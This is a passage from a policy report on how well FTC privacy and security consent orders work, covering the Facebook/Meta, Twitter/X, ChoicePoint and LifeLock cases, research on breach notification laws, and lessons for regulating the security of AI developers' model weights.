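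The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which replaced Facebook's earlier order, contains the most detailed version of the outside assessment requirement. Facebook still picks and pays the assessor, but both an independent committee of its board and an FTC official must approve the choice. Facebook can't remove the assessor without a majority vote of that committee. The committee meets the assessor every quarter, partly without management present.

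The order also changes how the assessor works. The assessor must judge how well each part of the privacy program operates and identify any gaps or weaknesses. The report must list the documents, tests and interviews behind each finding and explain why that evidence is enough. No finding may rest primarily on management's word, and the assessor must sign a statement to that effect. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, so hiding another incident like Cambridge Analytica would violate the order.

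The assessor has to keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a request. It can't refuse by claiming confidentiality, trade secrets or legal privilege. For an AI developer, this could create a security problem, because working papers on how the company protects its weights would help a thief steal the weights. An order on weights might require the assessor to store such papers only on the developer's premises and FTC staff to read them there.

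These changes address most of Gray's criticisms of how assessors gather evidence, but they do less about the assessor's incentives. Gray had suggested that the FTC hire and direct the assessor and send the company the bill. Under the new orders the company is still the client, so an assessor who wants to be chosen again has some reason not to be too harsh. The FTC can reject an assessor if it notices that the assessor is too lenient.

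### What Facebook's new assessor found

Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its outside assessor, and the FTC and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first report covered October 2020 to April 2021 and reached the FTC that July. According to Facebook (2021), the report was more than 230 pages long.

Protiviti found that the foundations of an effective program were in place but varied in maturity. It wrote that the gaps and weaknesses showed that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. For example, Facebook had not fully established independent standards and oversight for privacy.

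Facebook emphasized the report's favorable findings. In its letter to the FTC, it called the order a "watershed moment" and said it had expected a new program to need more work. It agreed that it should make its privacy staff a more independent check on the rest of the company, keep better records of its controls, and automate more of the work. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote publicly in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that the agreement had improved virtually every aspect of how the company protected privacy.

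Outsiders can't tell how serious the gaps were, because the public version of the Facebook privacy assessment redacts their number and most of the details. A Meta spokesman said the FTC had decided what to remove, with input from Meta and the assessor, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

Still, Protiviti's report was more useful to the FTC than PwC's clean opinion. The new rules probably explain much of the difference, since they required the assessor to look for weaknesses. But Protiviti was also a different firm, and it examined a program only six months old, which may explain some of the difference too.

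### The FTC's 2023 action and Meta's reply

In May 2023 the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* cited the findings in Protiviti's report as evidence that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy program. The agency proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program fully complied with the order and had no material gaps.

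The FTC also accused Meta of false statements, and its order does not attribute these charges to the assessor. One charge concerned Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Facebook had told parents that their children could talk only to contacts the parents had approved, but coding errors in 2018 and 2019 let some children join group chats and video calls with other people. The written rule was sound, so reading it would not have revealed the problem, but trying to start a group chat with unapproved contacts might have.

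Meta's head of communications called the FTC's action a "political stunt", according to JD Supra (2023). In its formal reply, Meta (2024) argued that its program more than satisfied the order, that it had addressed all of the 2021 findings, and that the 2023 assessment had affirmed the program's design and continued growth. If the 2023 assessment was as favorable as Meta says, the FTC was relying on outdated information when it proposed new restrictions. The public copy of the reply shows little more than its headings, so nobody outside the case can check Meta's description of the assessment.

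Meta has a broader complaint about fairness. The order requires the assessor to identify weaknesses, and almost any large program has some. A company that expects the FTC to treat each one as evidence of a violation will be less open with its assessor. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handled this differently in a 2016 data security order against Dwolla, a payments company. As Gray describes it, the Bureau assumed an audit would find some problems and required Dwolla to submit a plan for fixing them along with the report.

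Meta also argued that the FTC had no power to impose such far-reaching changes. The commissioners rejected Meta's challenge to their authority to modify the order (FTC, *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, 2025). In May 2025 an appeals court allowed Meta to continue its challenge in federal district court (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026 the government asked that court to let the FTC proceed (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). Meta has since argued that the court alone has jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

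The assessor reported the gaps within a year of the program's start, and the FTC took almost two more years to act. More than five years after the report, the parties are still arguing over who may change the order.

A similar pause clause for an AI developer would stop it from releasing a new model until the assessor had approved its security. The assessor's findings would then have an immediate effect, but the assessor would also be under great pressure to approve the model, because its client could have billions of dollars riding on the release.

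### Can only approved staff copy the weights?

A developer under an FTC order might state that only approved staff can copy its model weights. Facebook's 2020 order similarly limits access to stored user data to employees with a business need.

In an attestation, the assessor would start with the developer's written access policy and its list of approved people. The assessor would interview the managers who approve requests, look at the settings on the storage system, and check that former employees had lost their access. The assessor would also check whether each request in a sample of past requests had the right approval.

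Sampling can easily miss a few bad cases. Suppose the developer granted 400 requests during the period and four were improper. An assessor who checks 25 at random has about a 77% chance of missing all four. With a sample of 100, the chance is still about 31%. A computer could compare all 400 with the approval records, so there is little reason to sample.

The larger problem is that some people may be able to get the weights without requesting access. An engineer might be able to change the software that loads the weights onto a server so that it also sends a copy elsewhere. A cloud administrator might be able to read the backups. Neither would necessarily be on the list of approved people, so an assessor who checked only the list could find it accurate and miss them both.

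A technical test is better at finding such routes. The developer could store a dummy file with the same protections as the real weights and give hired testers the account of an ordinary employee who isn't approved to access the weights. The testers would try to copy the file by looking for passwords left in code, forgotten backups and servers running old software. If they succeeded, the claim would be false, regardless of the written policy. They could also try to move a large amount of data out of the network and record how long the security team took to notice.

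If the testers failed to break in, that would be good evidence that the defenses would stop an attacker with similar skills and time. It would be much weaker evidence that they would stop a state attacker, because a test cannot rule out flaws that the testers don't know about. The testers might have four weeks and mostly known techniques, while a foreign intelligence service might have years and a stock of software flaws that nobody else has discovered.

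The developer can partly get around this by giving the testers control of one machine inside the network, as if they had already used an unknown flaw to get there, and seeing whether the next layer of defense stops them. If they get through, the developer has found an important weakness. But even if that layer stops them, the state attacker may have another unknown flaw that gets past it.

A recruited insider is a different problem because the claim can remain literally true. If a foreign government bribes or threatens an approved employee into copying the weights, it is still true that only approved staff have copied them. The attestation might confirm that the developer screens its staff, but an employee can pass a background check and be recruited later.

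The developer could test part of this by asking an approved employee to try to copy the dummy file alone. The attempt would show whether the system requires a second person's approval and whether anyone investigates. But the second person might approve the request without looking closely, or might be working for the same government. Neither the assessor nor the testers can find out whom the staff are working for by examining the computers.

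## Twitter's record under its FTC orders

Twitter, now called X, has been under an FTC security order since 2011. While the first order was in force, Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees, a teenager took over some of the world's best-known accounts, and Twitter spent six years using data collected for security to target advertising. A second order, issued in 2022, led to a dispute over whether the FTC was enforcing the law or harassing the company's new owner, Elon Musk.

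### The 2009 break-ins and the first order

In January 2009 a hacker found a Twitter administrator's password by running a program that submitted thousands of guesses to Twitter's login page. The password was a common dictionary word in lowercase letters. The hacker reset several users' passwords and posted some of the new ones online, and other intruders used them to send false tweets from about nine accounts. One tweet, sent from President-elect Barack Obama's account to his more than 150,000 followers, offered a chance to win $500 in gasoline.

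In April a second hacker broke into an employee's personal email, found two passwords there and used them to guess the employee's administrative password, which was similar. The hacker could then read any user's private information and private tweets.

In its June 2010 complaint, the FTC contrasted these events with Twitter's privacy policy, in which the company claimed to use "administrative, physical, and electronic measures" against unauthorized access. Twitter had not locked accounts after repeated wrong password guesses or required hard-to-guess passwords. It had also failed to limit administrative controls to employees whose jobs required them, a weakness that recurred in later incidents.

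The FTC made the settlement final in March 2011. It barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about how it protected their nonpublic information. Twitter also had to run a security program and have an outside assessor review the program every other year for ten years. Twitter paid nothing, but each later violation could cost it up to $16,000.

### Two employees working for Saudi Arabia

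According to the Justice Department, Saudi officials began recruiting Twitter employees in 2014. Ahmad Abouammo, who handled media partnerships in the Middle East, looked up the contact details of critics of the Saudi government and received a luxury watch and about $300,000. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running, viewed data from more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015 with no work-related reason to do so.

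Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015, according to a 2018 New York Times report. Twitter suspended him, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. The company then told a few dozen users that government-backed attackers might have targeted them, without mentioning an employee. The Justice Department announced charges in 2019, and in August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent.

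This episode is the closest in Twitter's history to the theft of model weights by a recruited insider. Both men had access to internal systems, worked for a government and took information without disrupting the service. The order and its assessments are not known to have helped expose them, and the FTC never publicly charged Twitter over what they did.

### Security data used for advertising

From May 2013 Twitter asked users for a phone number or email address to help secure their accounts, for example by sending them login codes. It also used these details to target ads. Advertisers uploaded lists of people they wanted to reach, and Twitter showed ads to users whose details matched. According to the FTC, more than 140 million users provided contact details for security purposes during these years.

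The practice continued until September 2019, spanning about three of the order's two-year assessment periods. Twitter disclosed it publicly that October, and no assessor is known to have reported it earlier. That may not have been the assessor's fault, because the 2011 order required a review of Twitter's security program, and an assessor could review who was able to log in to the database without examining how the advertising system used the phone numbers.

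### The July 2020 takeover

On July 15, 2020, hackers led by Graham Ivan Clark, a 17-year-old from Florida, phoned Twitter employees, posed as the company's IT department and got them to enter their passwords on a fake login page. The hackers then used an internal tool to target 130 accounts and sent tweets from 45, including those of Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Apple and Barack Obama, whose account had been hacked once before. The tweets promised to double any bitcoin people sent, and brought in about $118,000.

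New York's financial regulator investigated because the hackers had also targeted cryptocurrency companies' accounts. It found that Twitter had lacked a chief information security officer since December 2019. Reuters reported that earlier in 2020 more than 1,000 employees and contractors could use tools like the one the hackers exploited. The FTC had criticized Twitter in 2010 for giving administrative control to people who didn't need it, and the problem evidently persisted nine years into the first order.

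### A penalty for misuse, not weak defenses

On May 25, 2022, the Justice Department sued Twitter on the FTC's behalf over the advertising, and Twitter agreed to pay $150 million. The government also accused Twitter of falsely claiming to follow European and Swiss privacy agreements, but did not charge it over the Saudi recruits or the 2020 takeover. The penalty was therefore for what Twitter did with data it already held, and is little guide to what a company under an order might pay for letting intruders in.

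Twitter earned $5 billion in 2021, according to Straight Arrow News' *Privacy violations cost Twitter $150 million*, so the penalty was 3% of that year's revenue, or slightly more than a dollar for each affected user. Khan and commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter were confident that it was large enough to keep Twitter from profiting, though their statement didn't estimate what Twitter had gained. In EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* (2022), a lawyer for the group called for further severe penalties and for privacy rules covering the whole market.

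All four commissioners supported the settlement but issued two statements. Khan and Slaughter stressed that a company can't cure a misleading request for data with a disclosure buried in its privacy policy. Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson pointed out that Twitter had disclosed the problem itself. They also traced the combination of a privacy program and a security program to the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook. Khan and Slaughter declined to compare the two settlements, arguing that no two violations or violators are exactly alike.

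### What the second order added

The FTC issued its new 20-year order the next day. Twitter had to review the risks of every new product that used personal information before launching it, limit access to databases, and monitor its systems for unauthorized attempts to take data. It also had to offer two-factor login that did not require a phone number. Its outside assessor was subject to much the same stricter rules as Facebook's. The Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty* adds that both agencies would monitor compliance.

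Twitter also had to report unauthorized access to personal information within 30 days of discovering it, if the incident affected at least 250 users. Alzabarah's searches would probably have required a report once Twitter knew about them. The 2020 takeover might not have, because the hackers targeted only 130 accounts, although one belonged to a former president. The number of affected users is a poor measure of severity in such a case, and it would be useless for the theft of model weights, where a single file may be the whole loss.

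### Peiter Zatko's allegations

Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", to lead its security a few months after the 2020 account takeovers. It fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a long disclosure to the FTC, the Justice Department and the SEC, and the press published it in August.

His most detailed allegations concerned access. He said that about half of Twitter's employees could reach its live systems and users' data, and that engineers built and tested software directly on those systems because Twitter had no separate place to do it. He also said that Twitter kept few records of what people did there, so it might not notice an employee who abused that access, and that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software. Twitter answered that its engineering and product staff could use the live systems only for a specific business reason.

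Zatko also alleged that foreign governments had agents on Twitter's staff. He said the Indian government had forced Twitter to hire at least one of its agents, who had access to sensitive data. He later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI had warned Twitter about an agent of China's Ministry of State Security. He also testified that when he raised his concern about another foreign agent, an executive replied that since Twitter already had one, it hardly mattered if it had more.

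In his third set of allegations, Zatko said that Twitter had never complied with the FTC's 2011 order. According to him, the agency had asked whether Twitter deleted the data of users who closed their accounts, and Twitter answered that it "deactivated" the accounts, which hid the fact that it often could not find all the data to delete. Twitter defended its compliance record by citing the outside assessments, in which it said Zatko had played no part. This is a weak defense because the FTC's older rules let an assessor rely heavily on what management said.

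More generally, Twitter called Zatko's account a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said it had fired him for poor performance. He had an obvious reason to resent the company. But some of what he said has since found support:

- **Access.** In January 2023 the Washington Post reported on a second whistleblower, a former engineer. He had told the FTC that any Twitter engineer could switch on an internal program once called "GodMode" and post from any user's account, even after the 2020 takeover.
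- **Foreign agents.** The jury convicted Abouammo two weeks before Zatko's disclosure became public. This confirmed that a government had recruited Twitter staff, but years before Zatko arrived. No public evidence has identified the Indian or Chinese agents he described.
- **Statements to the FTC.** The agency has never publicly charged Twitter with misleading it about deletion, so this remains an allegation.

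Zatko also told the senators that Twitter feared the French privacy regulator more than the FTC, because it could plan for a one-time FTC fine.

### Musk's takeover

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, after trying to back out of it partly because of Zatko's claims. About half the staff lost their jobs within days. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on November 9 and the chief privacy officer on November 10, according to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026). The general counsel's post had been empty since the takeover. Musk had also become the sole director, so the quarterly reports on the security program that the order required for the board were now due to him.

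The FTC said publicly that it was watching Twitter with deep concern, and it began demanding documents and answers. In December it sent a letter about the "Twitter Files", a series of reports by journalists whom Musk had invited to examine internal messages about content moderation. The FTC told Twitter to identify every journalist given access to internal communications, explain who had approved the access and why, and describe how it worked. The letter named four writers, including Matt Taibbi and Bari Weiss.

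By mid-2023 a new letter was arriving about every two weeks, according to X Corp. Before the 2022 settlement, the FTC had sent about fifteen letters in roughly two years. (X's petition claims in one place that it answered more than 200 letters and in another that it answered more than 200 demands. The second figure is the plausible one, because a single letter could contain dozens of demands.)

### Enforcement or harassment

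The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee accused the FTC of harassing Twitter in a March 2023 staff report. The majority counted more than 350 demands in about a dozen letters. Some were very broad, such as the demand for every internal communication relating to Musk. Others had little visible connection to privacy, such as questions about why Twitter had fired one of its lawyers and whether it was selling its office equipment. The FTC replied that its career staff were investigating compliance with an order that predated Musk's purchase.

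X's best evidence came from its outside assessor, the accounting firm EY. David Roque, who worked on the assessment, testified that he felt the FTC "was trying to influence the outcome of the engagement before it had started". As the petition quotes him, FTC staff gave EY a list of procedures they expected it to carry out, conveyed that they expected it to find deficiencies, and told it to expect significant follow-up if certain findings were missing. EY resigned in early 2023.

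But the same deposition suggests a less political reason to expect problems. Roque confirmed that many of the executives who knew the programs had left, along with the entire internal audit team and the compliance staff. A regulator would expect deficiencies in a program whose managers had just resigned, and the FTC's orders are meant to stop assessors from being too lenient. Still, telling an independent assessor what to find defeats the purpose of having one. Asking EY to test particular controls would have achieved the FTC's aim with less risk to EY's independence.

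In July 2023 X asked a federal court in California to end or modify the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. The government replied with testimony from former employees, who said Twitter had launched a new subscription service too quickly for its usual security and privacy reviews and had ignored company procedures in a rushed relocation of servers. In November Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied X's requests, holding that the court could not rewrite an order that the FTC itself had issued. His ruling did not settle whether the FTC had acted for political reasons.

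Khan defended the questions about journalists in a February 2024 letter to the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan. She wrote that the investigation had found that Musk told staff to give an outside writer unlimited access to Twitter's systems. Longtime security employees feared that this would expose users' private information and violate the order. By the FTC's account, they prevented a violation by disobeying Musk and having colleagues operate the systems for the writers.

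That makes it hard to accept X's claim in its petition that a legitimate purpose for the questions is "difficult to conceive". The order protects private messages, so the FTC had good reason to ask whether outsiders could read them. But some of its demands went further than that reason justified. It could have asked how the access worked without demanding every journalist's name, and it is hard to see why it needed every message about Musk.

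### X's 2026 petition

X went back to the FTC itself on May 15, 2026, when the agency had new leadership, and asked it to cancel the order or let it end by December 31, 2026, before preparations for the next assessment begin. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling* (2026) reports that critics hope to keep the order in place.

X argues first that Twitter no longer exists in any meaningful sense, because its owner, managers and culture have changed. It cites a 1995 decision in which the FTC set aside orders against National Comics, which had become DC Comics under new owners. But the order against Twitter expressly binds its "successors and assigns", as a group of senators noted in *Wyden, Colleagues Demand FTC Reject X's Petition to Evade Privacy Obligations* (Office of Senator Wyden). If new management were enough to end an order, a buyer could end one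 by replacing the executives. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), the senators warn that any bad actor could escape an order by changing its name.

X also relies on its new assessor, FTI Consulting, which reviewed the two years to May 2025 and found that X had "implemented and maintained" the required program, with no material violations. This finding is evidence in X's favor because the newer rules required FTI to look for weaknesses. But the public has only the sentences X chose to quote, and the petition blacks out even the names of the standards on which the program is based. A favorable assessment also doesn't show that X would keep the program if nobody checked it.

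In *Yeh v. Twitter*, a private lawsuit over the same use of phone numbers, a California appeals court held in January 2026 that Twitter's privacy policy had clearly disclosed that the numbers would be used for advertising. X argues that this removes the basis for the order. The FTC knew about the policy in 2022 and considered it insufficient, because Twitter had given users a different reason when it asked for their numbers. California's highest court has agreed to review *Yeh* on a separate question about who may sue. The appeals court's reasoning may persuade the commissioners, but they don't have to follow it.

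X estimates that the order has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022. Averaged over four years, the annual cost is less than 0.1% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. X also says the paperwork takes engineers away from artificial intelligence, noting that its corporate family includes xAI, which develops the Grok models. It cites the White House's AI Action Plan and the FTC's withdrawal of the Rytr order in support. If the FTC accepted this argument, a frontier developer could use it against almost any security order.

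The FTC took public comments on the petition until July 2, according to its notice. MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that twelve states led by Iowa supported X and privacy groups opposed it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) wrote that Khan's FTC appeared to have "weaponized" the order and asked the agency to reconsider how long its orders last. Check My Ads (2026) countered that X's current leadership poses a serious risk to privacy and data security. The California Business and Consumer Services Agency (2026) called the petition a request for a pardon.

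The order runs until 2042 unless the FTC ends it early. In *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders*, Swift (2026) expects other large technology companies to make the same request if X wins.

### What the orders detected

The routine checks required by the first order are not known to have exposed any of Twitter's major problems. Twitter itself admitted the advertising misuse, the hackers revealed the 2020 takeover by posting from famous accounts, and intelligence officials warned the company about the Saudi recruitment. Without Zatko's disclosures, outsiders would have known much less about who could access users' data.

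The FTC learned more once it used its powers under the second order to demand documents and question former staff. Even then, it knew where to look because the executives' resignations were in the news and the journalists were publishing their findings. If someone stole model weights and the theft stayed out of the news, the FTC would probably need an insider like Zatko to tell it where to look.

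## Whether FTC orders improved security

Twitter's record shows that a company can have serious security problems under an FTC order, but not how the company would have done without one. To find out whether orders work, researchers would have to compare companies under orders with similar companies that have none, or compare breach rates before and after an order. No published study appears to have done either. Nwankpa and Schooley (2025), in *Understanding the antecedents of repeat data breach incidents for firms*, point out that researchers have paid little attention even to the broader question of what makes a second breach more likely.

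### Why the effect is hard to measure

The FTC counts only about 90 data security actions since 2002. If a typical company of this kind had a 5% chance of a publicly known breach each year, 90 of them would have about 45 breaches in ten years. Orders that prevented a fifth of those would lower the total to 36, but even if the orders had no effect, chance would produce a total of 36 or fewer about one time in ten.

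The FTC also usually picks companies because something has gone wrong. If every company had a 10% chance of a breach each year, nine in ten of this year's victims would avoid a breach next year without changing anything. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the order appear to have caused that improvement.

An order can also make a company's security record look worse, because better logs reveal break-ins that the company would have missed before. State notification laws may have a similar effect. In *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?*, Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues examined 2,488 breaches from 2010 to 2016, about 11% of which were repeat breaches at the same organization. In their preliminary results, repeat breaches came sooner in states that require companies to notify the attorney general. Organizations in those states may have had worse security, or the requirement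 may have exposed more breaches.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by measuring security practices instead of breaches. Murciano-Goroff (2019) tracked when 213,810 companies updated their web server software before and after California passed its breach notification law, and found that companies with older software were more likely to be hacked. Researchers could do the same for companies under FTC orders, though the software on a developer's public web server would reveal little about the security of the machines that hold its model weights.

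### Companies that failed again

Without such a study, the best evidence comes from companies that got into trouble again after settling with the FTC.

| Company | First settlement | What happened later | What it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2002 | Hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key in 2023, months after the order expired | Nothing known to the FTC |
| ChoicePoint | 2006 | An intruder searched a database in 2008 | $275,000 in 2009 |
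| LifeLock | 2010 | The FTC alleged weak security and false advertising | $100 million in 2015 |
| Twitter | 2010 | It used security contact details for advertising, and hackers took over famous accounts in 2020 | $150 million in 2022, for the advertising |
| Google | 2011 | The FTC alleged false statements about tracking Safari users | $22.5 million in 2012 |
| Facebook | 2011 | Cambridge Analytica obtained users' data | $5 billion in 2019, over wider privacy charges |
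| Upromise | 2012 | The government alleged that its assessments were too narrow | $500,000 in 2017 |

Uber is not in the table because it was not yet under a final order when it hid its 2016 breach. Dividing the seven companies in the table by the number of companies under orders would not give a failure rate, since other failures may never have become public. Of the seven, only ChoicePoint and LifeLock paid over allegations that their security programs were too weak.

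### ChoicePoint

ChoicePoint sold personal information, including Social Security numbers and credit histories, to more than 50,000 businesses. According to the FTC, ChoicePoint approved customers who lied about their credentials, gave commercial mail drops as their addresses, and faxed multiple applications from public machines. It did not tighten its checks even after subpoenas alerted it to fraud going back to 2001. The breach it disclosed in 2005 exposed the personal information of more than 163,000 people and led to at least 800 cases of identity theft.

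The 2006 court order dealt directly with this weakness by requiring ChoicePoint to verify its customers' identities, visit some of their premises and audit how they used the data. ChoicePoint also had to run a security program and have an outside professional review it every two years until 2026.

According to the FTC, ChoicePoint turned off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases in April 2008 and didn't notice for four months. During that time, an unknown person searched the database for 30 days and compromised the information of 13,750 people. A company spokesman blamed human error and said ChoicePoint had added backups to prevent a repeat, according to InternetNews.com's *FTC Reprimands ChoicePoint for Latest Data Breach Incident*.

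ChoicePoint discovered the breach and reported it to the FTC. In October 2009 the company accepted a modified order and paid $275,000, or $20 per person affected. It also had to report to the FTC on the database's security every two months for two years. The consumers received checks for $18.17, according to *Victims of ChoicePoint data breach to receive redress checks* (2010).

The second breach affected less than a tenth as many people as the first, and ChoicePoint reported it, so the order may have done some good. But a review every two years was badly suited to catching this failure, because an assessor could easily have visited while the tool was running. A similar lapse at an AI developer could be disastrous, because a thief could copy a model's weights in less than four months even with a strict limit on outgoing data.

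### LifeLock

LifeLock sold protection against identity theft and advertised it by showing its chief executive's Social Security number on the side of a truck. In 2010 it agreed to pay $11 million to the FTC and $1 million to a group of 35 states over false claims about that protection. A court order required it to maintain a comprehensive security program and have it assessed by an outside party every two years.

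In July 2015 the FTC asked the court to hold LifeLock in contempt, alleging that the company had failed to maintain the required program from at least October 2012 to March 2014 (FTC, 2015). It also accused LifeLock of falsely advertising that it protected data as well as financial institutions do and that it sent alerts "as soon as" it saw signs of identity theft.

LifeLock's former security chief had made a similar allegation in a lawsuit. According to Business Insurance (2014), he said the company was taking only 27% of the minimum security measures it needed when he arrived in July 2013. He claimed LifeLock had fired him for uncovering such problems. Business Insurance later reported that LifeLock said it had dismissed him for other reasons.

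LifeLock responded that every outside audit under the order had found it in compliance. It also said, in a statement reproduced in *FTC takes action against LifeLock for alleged violations of 2010 order*, that it did not believe the alleged failures had allowed anyone to obtain members' data. In December it settled for $100 million, the most the FTC had ever obtained for violations of an order (FTC, 2015). Up to $68 million of that could go to customers who had brought a class action.

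The commissioners approved the LifeLock settlement three to one. In her dissenting statement, Ohlhausen (2015) argued that the FTC lacked the "clear and convincing" evidence that contempt requires. Reputable outside firms had certified that LifeLock met the payment card industry's security standard, and there was no evidence of a breach of subscribers' information. She noted that courts had declined to find contempt when experts disagreed about whether a company followed typical industry practice. The FTC had also treated the same standard as important evidence of reasonable security in its settlement with Wyndham, announced eight days earlier.

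The FTC majority replied in *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that certificates are not enough if the agency finds failures that put consumers' information at risk. It noted that Wyndham's order required more than a certificate, including formal risk assessments and proof of the assessor's independence.

The majority was right that a certified company can still have weak security. But Ohlhausen's point about proof was strong, and the Eleventh Circuit raised the same problem of disagreeing experts when it struck down the LabMD order in 2018. Outsiders could not weigh the evidence against LifeLock because the FTC filed its contempt motion under seal. A researcher studying the effect of FTC orders would therefore not know whether to count LifeLock as a company that passed its audits despite inadequate security, as the FTC claimed, or as a possible example of an order that worked.

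### Whether orders deter other companies

FTC orders might also improve security at companies that have never been under one. DFRLab notes that some of these companies use the orders as a guide.

Yet the same basic failures have kept appearing for two decades. The FTC cited unencrypted stored data in complaints from 2005 to 2024. DFRLab dates the latest of the FTC's nine complaints about SQL injection to 2023.

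This is less damning than it sounds, because eight of the nine companies in the SQL injection cases had settled by 2011. The ninth case, against CafePress, came more than a decade later. Companies may have learned from the early cases, but programming tools also improved. The FTC also turned to newer problems such as insecure apps and cloud storage, so its complaints don't measure how common each kind of failure was.

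A company's chance of facing an FTC action is small. The agency has brought about four data security actions a year, while the Identity Theft Resource Center recorded 1,093 breaches in 2016, a figure cited by Buckman and colleagues. That is fewer than four actions per thousand breaches, though many of the victims were hospitals, public bodies and others that the FTC mostly leaves to other regulators. If an order costs a company $17 million, as X estimates for its own, a 0.4% chance of getting one is an expected cost of about $68,000, which would matter little to a company deciding whether to spend millions on security.

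Customers don't seem to punish companies much either. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) finds no evidence that disclosing a breach costs a company enough revenue to make it improve its security.

### What notification laws achieved

The closest evidence to a measured test of FTC orders comes from research on state breach notification laws. States adopted these laws in different years, so researchers can compare states with a law to states still without one.

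Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, applied this approach to breaches from 2005 to 2019, comparing changes in breach numbers in states that adopted a law with changes elsewhere over the same period. They found no reduction in the number of breaches or records exposed, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Identity thefts did fall in the years up to 2010, but there was no significant effect over the full period.

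In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari found more encouraging results by examining how particular provisions affected identity theft reports to the FTC. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match that state's earlier record. Basic notification laws reduced reports by about 3–5%. Requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%, as did covering encrypted data. Requiring companies to disclose even low-risk breaches increased reports by about 5%.

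The researchers may disagree partly because they counted different things. A notification law makes more breaches public, so Vaaler and Greenwood's breach figures could hide a real decline in breaches. But they also studied identity theft with data from the same FTC database as Kesari, so the difference in their methods probably matters too.

Neither result applies directly to FTC orders, which require specific safeguards from one company rather than notices from every company. Still, Kesari found a larger effect for notifying regulators, which suggests that telling an official who can investigate may achieve more than sending a letter to customers. The evidence is even weaker for model weights, because their theft may never lead to an identity theft report.

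### The FTC's own case

The FTC mostly defends its orders by explaining how they ought to work. After rewriting them in 2019, it argued that specific safeguards make its expectations clearer and easier to enforce, and that closer supervision makes assessors more rigorous. It also expected sworn yearly certifications to force senior managers to learn about their company's security. These are sensible reasons to prefer the new orders to the old, but they don't show that companies under either had fewer breaches.

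The FTC did cite one number, from a 2013 study by Kwon, Ulmer and Wang. By the FTC's account, a company was 35% less likely to have a breach if its security chief, or equivalent, belonged to top management and had access to the board. The researchers' own sentence refers more generally to the involvement of "an IT executive", and to reports of breaches rather than breaches themselves.

The finding is also a correlation. A company that puts its security chief in top management probably already takes security more seriously than its competitors, and may spend more on it. A company that did so only because of an order might gain much less. FTC orders don't usually require this. The Illuminate order, for example, requires a yearly report to the board but doesn't require the security chief to be in top management.

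### Paperwork, ordinary breaches and state attackers

FTC orders almost certainly improve a company's documentation. Ten complaints in DFRLab's study cite a missing or inadequate written security program, and the orders routinely require one. A written plan helps during a break-in, when staff need to know who can shut a system down. But Facebook had a documented privacy program and a clean report from its assessor while the Cambridge Analytica problem went uncorrected.

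Orders probably also prevent some ordinary breaches, though nobody knows how many. Of the study's 14 orders issued after the LabMD ruling, 12 require penetration tests, seven require companies to log and monitor access to sensitive information, and six require multifactor login. A second login factor makes a stolen password less useful, even if the company added it only because the FTC required it. The FTC could look for improvement without waiting for breaches by collecting the penetration test results and checking whether testers found it harder to get in each year.

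There is no good public evidence that an FTC order has stopped a state attacker. Microsoft was under an FTC order when it should have retired the signing key that Chinese hackers later used, and Twitter was under its first FTC order when Saudi Arabia recruited two of its employees. These two failures don't prove that orders are useless against governments, particularly since a successful defense might never become public. But the FTC has rarely focused on the controls that matter most for model weights. Only four of the complaints in DFRLab's study allege that a company failed to monitor attempts to move data out of its network.

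Even an order limited to basic security could make it somewhat harder for a foreign intelligence service to break into a developer's systems. If former employees' accounts still work, the service can log in through one of them and doesn't need a secret software flaw.

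## Case-by-case enforcement compared with fixed security rules

Something has usually already gone wrong when the FTC decides what security a company should have had. A legislature or an agency can instead set the requirements in advance. In legal terms, a duty to take reasonable care is a standard, and a duty to scan for vulnerabilities every six months is a rule. A standard can cover threats nobody foresaw, but a company may not learn what it requires until a regulator applies it. A rule is clear in advance but can go out of date.

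### Settlements as a kind of common law

Judges create common law by deciding disputes one at a time and following earlier decisions. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that FTC settlements work in much the same way, although courts have reviewed very few of them. A settlement does not legally bind the FTC in its next case, but the agency rarely contradicts itself, so lawyers rely on past settlements when advising clients. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, told Solove and Hartzog that each order is meant for every company in a similar position. Joel Winston, a former FTC official who went into private practice, was surprised to find other lawyers studying every word of a new complaint "in search of hidden messages".

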